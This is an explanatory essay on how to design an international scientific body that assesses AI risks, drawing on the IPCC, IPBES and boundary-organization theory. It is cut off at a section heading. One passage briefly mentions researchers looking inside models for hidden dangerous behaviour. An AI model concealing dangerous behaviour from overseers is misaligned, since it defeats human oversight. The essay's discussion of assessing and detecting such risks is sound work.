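# How to design an international scientific body that assesses AI risks

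## What a scientific assessment body does, and which bodies assess AI

A scientific assessment is a structured judgement by experts of what existing research shows, written for people who must make decisions. The United Nations set up a standing committee to assess atomic radiation in 1955. The best-known assessment body is now the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, and governments have since copied parts of it for biodiversity, chemicals and, most recently, artificial intelligence. The two international assessments of AI so far are the International AI Safety Report, which began after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the reports of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), which started work in 2026. The people who design an assessment body decide who sets its questions, who writes, who checks the drafts and who may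 change the text. Those choices matter because the readers include rival governments and the companies under study, and even a sound report does little good if they disbelieve it, cannot use it or reject the process behind it.

### What an assessment is

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) is the biodiversity counterpart of the IPCC. Its guide for authors defines an assessment as a synthesis and critical evaluation of peer-reviewed research, "grey" literature (reports that no journal has reviewed) and other available knowledge, such as indigenous knowledge. Its authors do no new primary research, though they may re-analyse existing data and models to answer a specific question. They attach a confidence level to each finding, which reflects the quality, quantity and consistency of the evidence, according to the shorter guide by IPBES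 (2018). Findings should be relevant to policy without prescribing it.

A scientific assessment body reviews existing evidence rather than running experiments, testing models or deciding what may be released. To find out whether AI models help amateurs break into computer systems, a research team might recruit volunteers, give half of them a model and count how many succeed. A company or a government institute might test one model before release, and the result would hold for that model with those tools and settings. A regulator might look at both and forbid the release. An assessment body would gather the trials and tests, including those with conflicting results, and judge what they support together, how strongly, and what nobody has studied.

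The separation between assessing and regulating goes back to the radiation committee. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs et al., 2025) describes how the committee's members evaluate the sources and effects of radiation but leave safety standards to others, including the International Atomic Energy Agency. The paper credits this separation with preserving trust in the committee through periods of geopolitical tension, though that is an inference from one long-lived committee. It also notes that the committee depends on other bodies to act on its findings and cannot consider economic effects or policy options. Later bodies still adopted the separation, including the UN Panel, which neither sets nor enforces rules.

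### One question, from request to report

The IPCC's report on global warming of 1.5 °C followed the usual steps. In December 2015 the governments that adopted the Paris Agreement invited the IPCC to report by 2018 on the impacts of 1.5 °C of warming above pre-industrial levels and on the emission pathways that would lead to it. The IPCC accepted at a meeting in Nairobi in April 2016.

The next step was scoping, which fixes what a report will cover. Experts met in Geneva in August 2016, and the IPCC's member governments approved the outline in Bangkok that October. IPBES, the biodiversity platform, asks for a scoping document that usually contains the policy questions, chapter outlines, key datasets, a timetable and a cost estimate. The plenary, the meeting of all member governments, goes through the document paragraph by paragraph and can approve, postpone or refuse the assessment, or send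 the document back. The authors later write to the approved outline, so a question that governments drop during scoping is unlikely to return.

Governments and observer organizations then nominated 541 experts for the 1.5 °C report. The IPCC's bureaux, the elected groups that lead its three working groups, chose 74 of them as lead authors and 17 as review editors. The chapter teams invited another 133 people to contribute text, graphs or data. The authors were volunteers. IPBES expects its lead authors to give about 15% of their working time, and those who coordinate a chapter 20%.

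The authors cited more than 6,000 references, and reviewers commented on their drafts in rounds. According to the IPCC (2018), the first draft drew 12,895 comments, the second 25,476 and the final government draft 3,630. These 42,001 comments came from 796 expert reviewers and 65 governments. Review editors had to make sure that the authors properly considered every substantive comment. In the biodiversity platform, they must also ensure that the text reflects genuine controversies, and the guide warns them against imposing changes on the authors.

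The last step before publication is to approve the summary for policymakers, the short version that most officials will read. Governments approved the IPCC report's summary line by line in Incheon, South Korea, in the first week of October 2018, and the IPCC then accepted the underlying chapters. At the equivalent IPBES sessions, co-chairs and some of the authors attend to discuss whether proposed changes are compatible with the science in the report. After approval, the report goes to its users, in the IPCC's case the climate negotiators who had asked for it nearly three years earlier.

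### The bodies, and where the AI ones came from

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme created the IPCC in 1988. Its 195 member governments decide what it will assess. Volunteer scientists write the reports, which go to those governments and to the UN climate negotiations.

Governments founded IPBES in 2012 and modeled it on the IPCC and an earlier study, the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment. Independent experts write its assessments too, and a scientific committee of 25 selects them from nominees. The experts report to the member governments, often to inform work under a particular treaty, such as the Convention on Biological Diversity.

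The idea of an "IPCC for AI" took shape in 2023. That July, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, proposed an intergovernmental Commission on Frontier AI to establish a scientific position on the opportunities and risks of advanced systems, and named the IPCC and IPBES as similar institutions. The group included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI and academics, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They assigned safety standards, and possibly the monitoring of compliance, to a separate organization. They expected that the commission would have little research on advanced AI to assess and that its members would have to resist the politicization of their work.

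A temporary advisory group to the UN Secretary-General, convened the same year, made the idea a UN proposal in its 2024 report *Governing AI for Humanity*. In the Global Digital Compact, a September 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, governments committed to creating a scientific panel. The United Nations names the compact as the Panel's origin.

UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 created the UN Panel in August 2025 and set its terms of reference. Forty experts, serving in a personal capacity, write its reports. A secretariat of UN staff supports them, but according to the United Nations' *FAQ* the findings are not subject to UN review or approval, so the Panel holds no session like the one in Incheon. The members present an annual report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting of governments and other interested parties, and may issue short thematic briefs on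 single subjects in between. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026, days before the first Dialogue in Geneva. The next annual report is due for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

The nations at the Bletchley summit mandated the International AI Safety Report and are its first readers. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the writers kept full discretion over the content. The report covers what general-purpose AI systems can do, what risks they bring and how to make them safe. The UN Panel's remit is wider and includes opportunities, for instance in health and farming.

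The two AI bodies overlap in people and in evidence. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. The Panel's first report relies on the Safety Report for several of its central claims, including its account of how little outsiders can check in AI companies. Agreement between the two therefore does not amount to two independent confirmations.

### What makes AI hard to assess

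Ho and colleagues worried that there was too little research. Three years later there was a great deal, but the first UN report faced other difficulties: experts dispute the evidence, frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models) hold much of it, and capabilities change between drafting and publication.

Evidence on how AI affects work and wages, for example, is disputed. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites a US study in which employment fell by roughly 15%, in relative terms, among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish data that show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. In one passage, the Panel takes this contrast as evidence that the same technology has different results under different institutions. That may be right, but the US figure covers only one age group in certain occupations, and the results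 could also differ because the studies looked at different people or used different measures. The Panel is more careful in its list of evidence gaps, where it writes that current research allows no clear conclusion about the shape of labour-market effects.

More data of the same kind would not necessarily settle such disputes. The Panel also cites a survey in which economists, AI researchers and experienced forecasters estimated how AI would affect productivity. Most of their disagreement remained even when they assumed the same rate of AI progress, because they differed about how labour markets would absorb the technology.

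Outsiders often lack the access they need to assess AI safety. Frontier developers can observe their systems in ways that outsiders cannot, and they design most of the methods for testing them. The UN Panel reports that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, although the law requires some disclosures. The Panel's own pages on cyberattacks also depend on what developers share. They describe how Anthropic's Mythos model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let a remote attacker crash a machine with two malformed packets. For this and similar discoveries by Mythos, the Panel relies on Anthropic's announcement and an account by engineers at Mozilla, who had used the model to find flaws in the Firefox browser. Outsiders can check such flaws once someone has published them, so the discoveries are not in much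 doubt. But outsiders cannot easily establish how often the model fails or what else it can do, because Anthropic had restricted access to selected partners.

The third difficulty is that published results go out of date. The Panel reports that on RE-Bench, a set of tasks in AI research engineering, AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) beat human researchers on tasks of up to two hours and did less well on eight-hour tasks. It warns that capabilities had improved since those results appeared, which makes them "a floor, not a ceiling". The Panel's summary also cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months, and a chart in the report shows the doubling time falling from 6.6 months to 4.6 months after October 2024.

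The 1.5 °C report took 34 months from invitation to approved summary, enough time for five to eight doublings at the rates the UN Panel cited. Review adds to the lag by design. For example, IPBES lets authors add new literature in the final drafting stage only in exceptional circumstances. The UN Panel produced its preliminary report about three months after its first meeting and left wider consultation with outside experts for later.

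### The evidence dilemma

Governments face what the UN Panel, following the Safety Report, calls an evidence dilemma. Major decisions about AI made now, with too little scientific evidence, may address the wrong harm or block a useful product, but by the time the evidence arrives it may be too late to prevent a harm that nobody can reverse. Governments also lack evidence about which remedies to choose. The Panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to companies' voluntary commitments, and found that they rarely come with any measure of whether they work.

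The Panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and lists responses. Evaluators can replace fixed question-and-answer tests with tasks that a system carries out in a changing environment. Researchers can look inside models for signs of hidden dangerous behaviour, if companies give them deep enough access. Developers and regulators can use incident reports and anonymized usage records to track what systems do after release.

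All of these are ways of producing evidence, whereas the General Assembly gave the Panel a mandate to synthesize and analyse "existing research". Its members can point out that a measurement is missing, but someone else has to make it. The United Nations nevertheless describes the Panel as an "early-warning system". Early warnings tend to rest on a few recent results, often from a single company, that no one has yet repeated, and this is the kind of evidence that an assessment handles worst. The warning may come too late if the Panel holds such results back until other teams have confirmed them. If it publishes at once, it puts its name to claims that may prove wrong, and it needs a way to tell readers how weak the evidence still is.

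## What makes an assessment credible, salient and legitimate

Researchers who study how governments use science have three terms for describing conflicts such as the one between warning promptly and waiting for confirmation. Credibility is how far the intended audience believes the evidence and reasoning to be scientifically sound. Salience is how far an assessment answers questions that decision-makers face, in time for them to use it. Legitimacy is how far those affected see the process as fair, unbiased and respectful of their interests and views. These standards come from studies, done around 2000, of water, farming, fisheries and climate forecasting. The studies grew out of an older argument in sociology about where science ends and politics begins.

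### Boundary work

Philosophers and sociologists had long looked for criteria that separate science from other intellectual activities. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, treated the separation as a practical problem for scientists and called their efforts to solve it boundary work. Scientists do boundary work when they tell a parliamentary committee that a question is one for politicians, or when they dismiss a rival's theory as pseudoscience. Gieryn argued that this work helps scientists win intellectual authority and career opportunities, deny both to people they call pseudoscientists, and protect their research from political interference. Gieryn (1998), in *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, later examined disputes over phrenology, cold fusion and organic farming and found no stable criteria that absolutely distinguish science from non-science.

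The founders of an assessment body write boundaries of this kind into its rules. They may let authors estimate the chance of a harm but not recommend a ban, or let governments comment on drafts but not pick the authors. If Gieryn is right, the nature of science doesn't determine exactly where these boundaries should go, so the founders have to choose and defend their choice.

An assessment body can mix science and politics too much or separate them too much. Research on US regulators and their scientific advisers had suggested that blurring the line between the two can lead to more productive policy than strict separation. Guston (2001), in *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, accepted this but warned that if people can move the line at will, scientists may start to argue the way politicians do (the politicization of science), or politicians may treat disputes about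 values as technical questions (the "scientification" of politics). Clark, Tomich and colleagues (2010), in *Toward a General Theory of Boundary Work*, describe how too much separation keeps researchers from learning from practice or contributing to it.

### Answering to two principals

Guston (1999), in *Stabilizing the Boundary between US Politics and Science*, proposed that an organization serving both politicians and scientists could keep the boundary between them stable. He studied the office that handles technology transfer at the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency. Politicians pay for research but cannot easily observe how productive the researchers are. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent who may slack off unobserved. The politicians responded by rewarding innovation they could measure.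 In Guston's account, the office succeeded because it worked as an agent for both groups. A patent, for instance, let politicians measure productivity and let scientists establish that they had made a discovery first.

Guston suspected that many such "boundary organizations" existed. Guston, Clark and colleagues (2000), in *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, gave three criteria for recognizing one:

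- It gives people the opportunity, and sometimes the incentive, to create "boundary objects", such as patents, models or reports, which each side can use for its own purposes. It does the same for "standardized packages", such as model agreements for joint research, which change how both sides work.
- People from both sides take part, along with professionals who often mediate between them.
- It works between politics and science and has a distinct line of accountability to each.

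The argument depends mostly on the accountability criterion. An organization with a single patron has a strong incentive to please it, but one that needs the support of two opposed patrons risks losing the support of one whenever it favours the other, so neutrality becomes its safest strategy. Guston's example is the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on technical questions. Democrats and Republicans both sat on its governing board, and its staff had to write studies that either party could use. It gained a reputation for political neutrality. Answering to both parties may have kept the office neutral, but it did not prevent a new Republican majority from abolishing it in 1995, mainly, in Guston's view, to show fiscal discipline.

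The Health Effects Institute is closer to the situation in AI, because regulators and an industry distrusted each other's science. In the late 1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry were fighting over emission standards, and Congress had just required manufacturers to prove that their products did not threaten public health. The two sides agreed to contribute about $3 million each to an institute that would sponsor new research on vehicle pollution and review existing studies. They approved appointments to its board, first chaired by the former Watergate prosecutor Archibald Cox, but the board then acted independently. One expert committee chose the research and another published critiques of the results. In 1993 a National Academy of Sciences review found that the institute's research was of high quality but not relevant or timely enough. An organization that answers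 to both sides can therefore produce sound work that its sponsors struggle to use.

Guston and colleagues offered these cases as a "plausibility probe" to find out whether such organizations existed and whether the idea deserved a proper test. They did not claim to have tested it. The theory would also have to be extended to cover an international body on AI. The Office of Technology Assessment dealt with two parties in one legislature, whereas the governments in the United Nations have many conflicting interests. The body would also need evidence from frontier developers but should not answer to them.

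### The three standards

Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, asked what qualities information must have before people will act on it. They start with one scientist advising one decision-maker. The two must talk so that the scientist studies something the decision-maker can use, which is the problem of salience. If a second scientist gives conflicting advice, the decision-maker must also judge whom to believe, so credibility matters. With several decision-makers, legitimacy matters too, because they must agree that the questions and experts were chosen fairly. An international AI assessment involves many scientists and many decision-makers, so it needs all three.

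Salience depends partly on timing and scale. A farmer, for example, needs to know when the rain will come as well as how much will fall. Most readers cannot check a technical finding themselves, so they judge credibility "by proxy", from the process, the people involved and the organization's record. They judge legitimacy by who took part, who chose the participants, and how the organizers produced, checked and distributed the information.

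Cash and colleagues argue that an assessment must reach a minimum on credibility, salience and legitimacy with several audiences at once, and that a surplus on one does not make up for a shortfall on another. The Global Biodiversity Assessment of 1995 was scientifically strong. According to *From science to policy* (Cash and Clark, 2001), it ran to over 1,000 pages and involved more than 1,500 scientists, and the UN Environment Programme presented it to the governments that had joined the Convention on Biological Diversity. Those governments had little interest in the questions the scientists had asked, and they largely ignored the assessment. The early IPCC had a different weakness, as participants from developing countries questioned an assessment that few scientists from their part of the world had worked on. Cash and colleagues do not say where the minimum levels lie, and they expect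 them to vary between issues and over the life of a single issue.

*Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2003) names three functions that help make an assessment credible, salient and legitimate at once: communication, translation and mediation. In its case study of the Pacific ENSO Applications Center, which forecasts the effects of El Niño for US-affiliated islands, communication meant regular meetings at which water managers, farmers and fishing companies told climate modellers what information they needed from them. Translation means explaining jargon and also probability, which forecasters in southern Africa struggled to explain to farmers. Mediation is bargaining over who decides what. In south-west Nebraska, farmers and state officials chose the questions for a computer model of the region's groundwater, such as what a cap on pumping would do,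 while federal scientists kept control of the modelling and its peer review.

### How strong the evidence is

Cash and colleagues drew on a literature review, workshops with practitioners and original case studies in four areas. In two of these areas, they compared places with and without an intermediary.

The groundwater study covered parts of the US Great Plains. Cash interviewed more than 80 scientists, officials, advisers and farmers and surveyed 220 county farm advisers. In Nebraska, the manager of a water district and the local farm adviser had brought scientists and farmers together since the 1970s. Both answered to two sides. The adviser, for example, was hired by a local board and also reported to a department of the state university. Several districts in Texas lacked such links. By the late 1990s their managers wanted to limit pumping but had no model that would convince local people.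 The contrast fits the theory, though the districts also worked under different state laws. Cash and colleagues compare whether managers obtained a usable model, but they give no figures on whether the groundwater fell more slowly in districts that had one.

For El Niño forecasts, they contrast the Pacific centre with southern Africa, where a New York research institute had begun to act as an intermediary but struggled because it was foreign. Farmers there often received forecasts late and could not interpret them. But they may also have lacked the means to act on a forecast, which no intermediary could have supplied.

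The remaining areas provide less evidence. An international maize and wheat centre in Mexico had started to involve farmers in plant breeding, but Cash and colleagues say that future research must determine the effects. They also report that Canada opened its North Atlantic fish-stock assessments to more groups after heavy criticism, and that "preliminary interviews" suggest gains in credibility and legitimacy. The example most like a global assessment body is the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, which advises 19 governments. Cash and colleagues describe its reforms but were still studying how the people involved judged them.

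The 2003 paper drew on a wider base of evidence, which *Volcano alert level systems*, a study of eruption warnings, puts at more than 30 case studies. In 2010, however, Clark and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original research, cautioned that most of the evidence in the field came from single local or national cases, and that most of those concerned fairly simple situations in a few countries of Europe and North America.

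Clark and colleagues followed up their own work with a study of a tropical forest programme that had worked since 1994 at sites in Africa, Asia and Latin America. They found six kinds of boundary work, more than earlier studies had documented, and concluded that each needs its own strategy. Participation, governance and boundary objects were again important. However, this was not a demanding test of the theory, because the programme had won an award for its science and gave the study institutional support.

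Their classification is still useful for AI. It separates advice to one decision-maker from support for several who are negotiating with each other. In a negotiation, it matters whether the parties see the knowledge as coming from one authoritative source, which Clark and colleagues call "assessment", or from several that may conflict, which they call "political bargaining". If the Safety Report and the UN Panel disagreed, each government could cite the one that suited it.

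The reasoning can also become circular. A researcher who knows that governments ignored a report can easily conclude that it lacked salience, and the theory then explains every failure after the event. To test the theory, researchers would have to measure a report's credibility, salience and legitimacy before knowing whether anyone used it. The case studies are good evidence that an assessment can fail in several ways, but much weaker evidence of how much credibility a designer should give up for a given gain in salience. Cash and colleagues acknowledge that they had found no successful formula for the balance.

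### Where the standards conflict

The conflicts arise through particular mechanisms, and a designer who knows the mechanism can sometimes avoid the conflict.

Government control is the most contentious case. A government that has helped to choose the questions and has approved the text will find it harder to call the process unfair. But readers judge credibility by indirect signs, and they discount a finding if they think interests rather than science determined it. Canadian fisheries show both effects. Cash and colleagues found that fishery managers generally trust and use results more when scientists work more directly with them. But fishermen who worked close to shore distrusted Canada's scientific committee because they saw the government department around it as politicized. Control therefore makes an assessment more legitimate mainly to those who hold it. The UN Panel's founders kept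 governments from approving its findings, which favors credibility with other readers over legitimacy with governments.

Review can make an assessment more credible but less salient. Each round of comments may catch errors and let critics state their objections, but it also takes time. Collins and Evans (2002) observed in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* that political decisions are made faster than scientific consensus forms, and in AI the evidence may change during the review. Authors who keep officials at a distance to protect their own independence may also make an assessment less salient, because they may never learn which decision the officials are about to make.

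Choosing members raises a similar problem. A small group of leading specialists may be highly credible to other specialists, but sceptics, people outside the mainstream and people from poorer countries may see it as closed to them. If the organizers admit more groups, those groups may want different questions answered. For example, if security officials ask for an assessment of AI-assisted cyberattacks and other members widen it to cover schools and farming, more people will see the process as fair, but the officials may no longer find the answer they need in the assessment.

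One choice can also improve an assessment on two of the three standards, or on all of them. Before the cod stocks off Newfoundland and Labrador collapsed, the scientists who made the official assessments counted the catches of large offshore vessels and judged the stock healthy. Inshore fishermen were already catching fewer fish, but the scientists had no comparable way to include the fishermen's observations. The fishermen objected mainly that the process was unfair. Their smaller catches also correctly suggested that the stock was declining, so a fairer process would probably have been more accurate. In the Pacific, local managers supplied data on rainfall and streams, which improved the forecasts and gave the managers more reason to trust them.

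In each of these cases, the newcomers brought knowledge that the scientists lacked. When newcomers bring only a preferred conclusion, legitimacy and credibility do conflict. Many people bring both knowledge and a preferred conclusion, as an engineer at a frontier developer would. Cash and colleagues recommend a "selectively permeable" boundary, which lets questions and data through and keeps politics out of the analysis. The organizers of a US national climate assessment took a similar approach, first gathering regional groups to help set the agenda, then leaving the analysis to a narrower set of experts. Under this model, the engineer could supply test results and explain them but would have no vote on what they show.

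### Objections and replies

Critics point out that all three standards are perceptions, which differ between audiences, and Cash and colleagues say so themselves. In their groundwater example, state officials trust the state geological survey because it employs the best geologists and submits its work to peer review, while landowners distrust it because its geologists do not know local conditions. The reply to the critics is to name each audience and judge separately whether it finds the assessment credible. People are also more willing to find a source credible when others already do.

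Whether people see an assessment as credible and legitimate also depends on its findings. A government that dislikes a finding has a motive to call the process unfair, and opponents of an assessment play up any uncertainty in it. A complaint about the rules is stronger evidence that the process is unfair if the government made it before anyone knew the findings.

A body with famous members, a balanced list of nationalities and several rounds of review can look legitimate, and even credible, and still publish a false conclusion. Collins and Evans describe how scholars had pressed to include more people in technical decisions for the sake of political legitimacy. Including more people may make a decision more acceptable, but it improves the technical judgement only if the people added know something relevant.

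Cash and colleagues reply that credibility changes over time, as users see whether the scientists "got it right". This works well for seasonal forecasts, which users can check against the weather every year, but badly for rare disasters and for AI models that developers replace before anyone can check what an assessment said about them. The framework is a theory of why people use information, not of whether the information is true, so a designer has to add separate checks on accuracy, such as comparing past findings with later evidence.

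The co-production school questions whether science and politics can be separated. Its best-known member, Sheila Jasanoff, studied scientific advisers to US regulators and uses "co-production" to mean that people create knowledge and social order at the same time. On this view, no one can finish the science first and then hand it over to politics. In a report on whether AI destroys jobs, for example, someone has to decide whether to count jobs, hours or wages, whether to give a separate figure for young workers, and how large a fall is worth reporting. Each choice affects the finding and helps determine whose losses governments will notice. A "selectively permeable" boundary does not solve this, because the people who choose the questions have already shaped the answers. A body that promises neutrality, as IPBES does, may even hide such choices behind its scientific authority.

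Guston would accept much of this. The idea of the boundary organization comes from the same tradition, and Guston and colleagues describe it as a place where co-production happens, because people inside it keep renegotiating the line so that those outside can rely on it. *Crafting Usable Knowledge for Sustainable Development* (Clark, van Kerkhoff and colleagues, 2016) later based its advice to researchers on co-production, so at least one of the main developers of the three standards saw no contradiction between them and co-production.

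Even if no natural line separates science from politics, an assessment body still needs a rule about who may change a sentence in its report, and some rules are easier to abuse than others. The co-production argument offers no basis for choosing among them. Guston and colleagues admitted in 2000 that there was "little sense" of how much blurring of the line helps and how much does damage. But the argument does affect how a body should describe itself. The body should publish its choices of scope, measures and members, with its reasons, because close scrutiny of those choices would discredit any claim to stand outside politics.

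### Tests for a designer or critic

The table turns the definitions and failures above into checks for draft rules or published reports. Nobody has validated them as a set. Because audiences differ, each check needs a named audience, such as governments that host frontier developers, governments that do not, or independent researchers.

| Standard | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Trace a sample of the main findings back to the evidence they cite. | The evidence is weaker than the wording, or several citations lead back to one company's announcement. |
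| Credibility | Ask experts who took no part, including known critics, whether the report treats the evidence fairly. | They reject the reasoning, or their answers depend on their nationality or employer. |
| Credibility | Compare drafts from before and after governments, funders or companies commented. | A finding changed and nobody recorded a scientific reason. |
| Credibility | Compare earlier findings with later evidence. | The body never looks back, or its errors all lean the same way. |
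| Salience | Before the authors start, list the decisions that the report should inform and their dates. | Nobody can name a decision, or the report will come out after it. |
| Salience | Ask officials to explain a finding in their own words and say how it bears on their choice. | They misread the probability, or the finding fits every option equally well. |
| Salience | Look for the report in later laws, budgets and negotiations. | Officials ignore it, or commission another report on the same question. |
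| Legitimacy | Compare the people who face the risks with those who set the questions and wrote the text. | An affected group appears only among the reviewers, or nowhere. |
| Legitimacy | Ask governments and other affected groups to judge the rules before they know the findings. | A group already calls the rules unfair. |
| Legitimacy | Follow a sample of objections from arrival to reply. | Authors answer powerful governments and leave others without a reply. |
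| Legitimacy | Find out who could dismiss the leaders or end the funding. | One government, party or company could do it alone. |

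## What the biodiversity platform tried and how it turned out

IPBES, the biodiversity platform, is a closer precedent than most bodies for an international assessment of AI. Its founders had watched the IPCC for two decades. They copied its structure, gave the new body more tasks and tried to include knowledge not published in journals. IPBES reports have since supplied facts and even vocabulary for a global agreement on nature, but governments have been slow to act on its findings.

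### Seven years of negotiation

In January 2005, a conference in Paris proposed consultations on whether biodiversity needed an international mechanism of scientific expertise. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, the first worldwide appraisal of ecosystems and what people gain from them, was in its final year and had no permanent successor. The French government supported two years of regional consultations, while the UN Environment Programme ran its own follow-up to the Millennium Assessment. The two efforts merged in 2008, according to *Summary of the Twelfth Session of the Plenary* (Bansard, Bertram and colleagues, 2026), a report for a news service that covers environmental talks.

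Governments and other interested groups then met three times. In Putrajaya, Malaysia, in 2008, they recommended first finding out what existing bodies failed to cover. In Nairobi a year later, they discussed possible functions and structures. In Busan, South Korea, in June 2010, they agreed to ask the UN General Assembly to act. The Assembly told the Environment Programme to convene a plenary, and delegates needed two sessions to settle the rules. They adopted the founding resolution in Panama City in April 2012 and chose Bonn for the secretariat. By comparison, governments took only eleven months to go from promising the UN Panel on AI to adopting its founding resolution.

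In *The IPCC Experience and Lessons for IPBES*, Compagnon and Cramer (2016) argue that the platform resembles the IPCC because governments wanted to keep some control over assessments that might have far-reaching consequences. (Cramer had worked in both bodies.) In the 1980s, the US and British governments distrusted the UN Environment Programme, whose director was campaigning for a climate treaty, and wanted climate scientists to report to governments instead. Developing countries, which had few scientists in the early IPCC, feared that it would promote the interests of rich countries. In Busan, governments kept the plenary but added capacity building to the platform's tasks, so that poorer countries could help produce assessments as well as receive them.

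### Who does what

The plenary approves scoping documents and summaries, sets the budget and elects two smaller bodies that run the platform between sessions. The Bureau, whose members represent the UN's regions, oversees administration. The Multidisciplinary Expert Panel, whose 25 members serve for three years, selects authors and oversees the scientific work. Each assessment has its own author team, led by two or three co-chairs. Scientific societies, Indigenous organizations, companies and campaign groups may attend the plenary as observers.

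This arrangement gives scientists their own committee, but governments elect its members, and who sits on it affects what counts as expertise. Early critics complained that natural scientists dominated the platform. By 2015, Compagnon and Cramer counted four social scientists among the committee's 25 members: an anthropologist, an economist, a geographer and a management scholar.

The agreement in Busan gave the platform four functions:

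- Assessment is the best known and takes most of the authors' time.
- Policy support means collecting tools and methods that governments can use to apply the findings, and helping them to do so.
- Capacity building includes training younger researchers as fellows on assessment teams and meeting the officials who handle the platform's work in each country.
- Knowledge generation means finding gaps in research and persuading others to fill them.

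The knowledge function is the most unusual. Under the plan for 2026 and 2027, staff and experts will present research funders with the research gaps identified in a report on business, and will count the projects or funding that follow. Bansard and colleagues now list communication as the fourth function, but work on research gaps continues under another of the programme's objectives.

### The first reports and two reviews

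The first two assessments, on pollination and on computer models of biodiversity, came out in February 2016. Four regional reports and one on land degradation followed in March 2018. In May 2019, governments meeting in Paris approved the summary of the *Global Assessment*, the platform's largest report so far. Its 145 authors, from 50 countries, drew on about 15,000 sources over three years. They divided what nature does for people into 18 categories and found that 14 had declined since 1970, while harvests of crops, fish and materials had risen. Most newspapers led with the estimate that about a million species face extinction.

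The same session received an external review of the platform's first work programme. Stevance, Bridgewater and colleagues (2020), who had worked on the review, described its findings in *The 2019 Review of IPBES and Future Priorities*. They said the platform's assessments had been successful but urged it to do more than assess if it was to affect policy.

Another outside panel reviewed the platform midway through its current programme, which runs to 2030, and presented its recommendations in February 2026. Bansard and colleagues report that the panel found high productivity, scientific integrity, growing visibility and progress in combining different kinds of knowledge. It also found problems with funding, the strain of running several assessments at once and how little governments used the results, a problem the first review had raised in 2019. Members welcomed the review and asked for a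 costed plan to carry out its recommendations. They will consider the plan in the second half of 2027.

### Admitting Indigenous and local knowledge

Indigenous and local knowledge is what communities learn by living in a place and managing it, and it is often passed on by word of mouth. It may cover places that no scientist has monitored, or periods before monitoring began. The platform's founders also had a political reason to include it, because Indigenous peoples own, manage or use at least a quarter of the world's land and are subject to many conservation policies.

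Putting this knowledge into a scientific assessment is hard. Journal reviewers cannot easily check an oral account, and herders may know their own pasture very well but nothing about pastures elsewhere. Ownership is also a concern, because companies have patented uses of plants that communities had known for generations, and some knowledge is sacred or private.

The platform tried out its answer on the pollination assessment. In December 2014, authors met knowledge holders at a workshop in Panama to discuss bees, honey gathering and farming, and used the material in the report. In 2017 the plenary adopted a general approach with four steps:

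1. Community members help to define the questions while experts are still scoping the assessment.
2. Authors gather evidence from published studies, community documents, online calls for contributions and workshops.
3. Knowledge holders review the drafts to see whether the authors have represented them properly.
4. The platform returns the findings to communities in a form that they can use.

Throughout, the platform is supposed to obtain free, prior and informed consent, meaning that a community knows how authors will use its knowledge and can refuse before they use it. Recent assessments also have a liaison group of authors responsible for this work.

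The platform still needed a way to judge whether a local observation is correct. *Connecting Diverse Knowledge Systems for Enhanced Ecosystem Governance* (Tengö et al., 2014), which became influential in the platform, proposed that each community of knowledge test its own claims by its own standards. Assessment authors then compare the results and record where they agree, add to each other or conflict. This avoids making scientists the judges of everything, but it gives assessment authors no rule for deciding who is right when results conflict.

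The *Global Assessment* applied the approach on a large scale. Its summary reports, for example, that 72% of the indicators developed by Indigenous and local communities showed nature getting worse. The finding depended on local knowledge, but it covers only indicators that somebody had recorded, and these may not be typical. It also agrees with the scientific evidence, so it offers little insight into how authors would handle a contradiction between the two.

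Several of the people who did this work reviewed it afterwards in *Working with Indigenous and Local Knowledge in Large-Scale Ecological Assessments* (McElwee et al., 2020). They considered it more systematic than earlier global attempts and said that it had improved the report. But the report's authors had relied heavily on published accounts of local knowledge, and few of them were Indigenous. This is a serious limitation, because if a researcher records what a community knows, publishes it in English and then cites it in an assessment, the knowledge has passed through most of the usual scientific filters and may have lost its context.

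*Knowing like a global expert organization*, which compares the two big environmental bodies, is more critical. It describes the IPCC as offering a "view from nowhere", built on mathematical models of the whole planet, and IPBES as seeking a "view from everywhere", assembled from knowledge of many places. It argues that both offer views from somewhere, which powerful participants have helped to shape. IPBES's attempt still has value, but inviting people with more kinds of knowledge is not enough to give them equal influence.

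Complaints at the plenary in February 2026 support this. *IPBES 12 Highlights* (Bansard, Bertram and colleagues, 2026) records that one delegation called the integration of Indigenous and local knowledge in the new business report inadequate. Representatives of Indigenous peoples objected that they had too little funding to attend. The platform's own indicator will not show whether integration is improving, because it tracks only whether summaries include information on this knowledge or its holders. A chapter could mention local knowledge often without that knowledge affecting any of its conclusions. It would be more informative to ask authors which findings they would have written differently without it.

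### The dispute over "nature's contributions to people"

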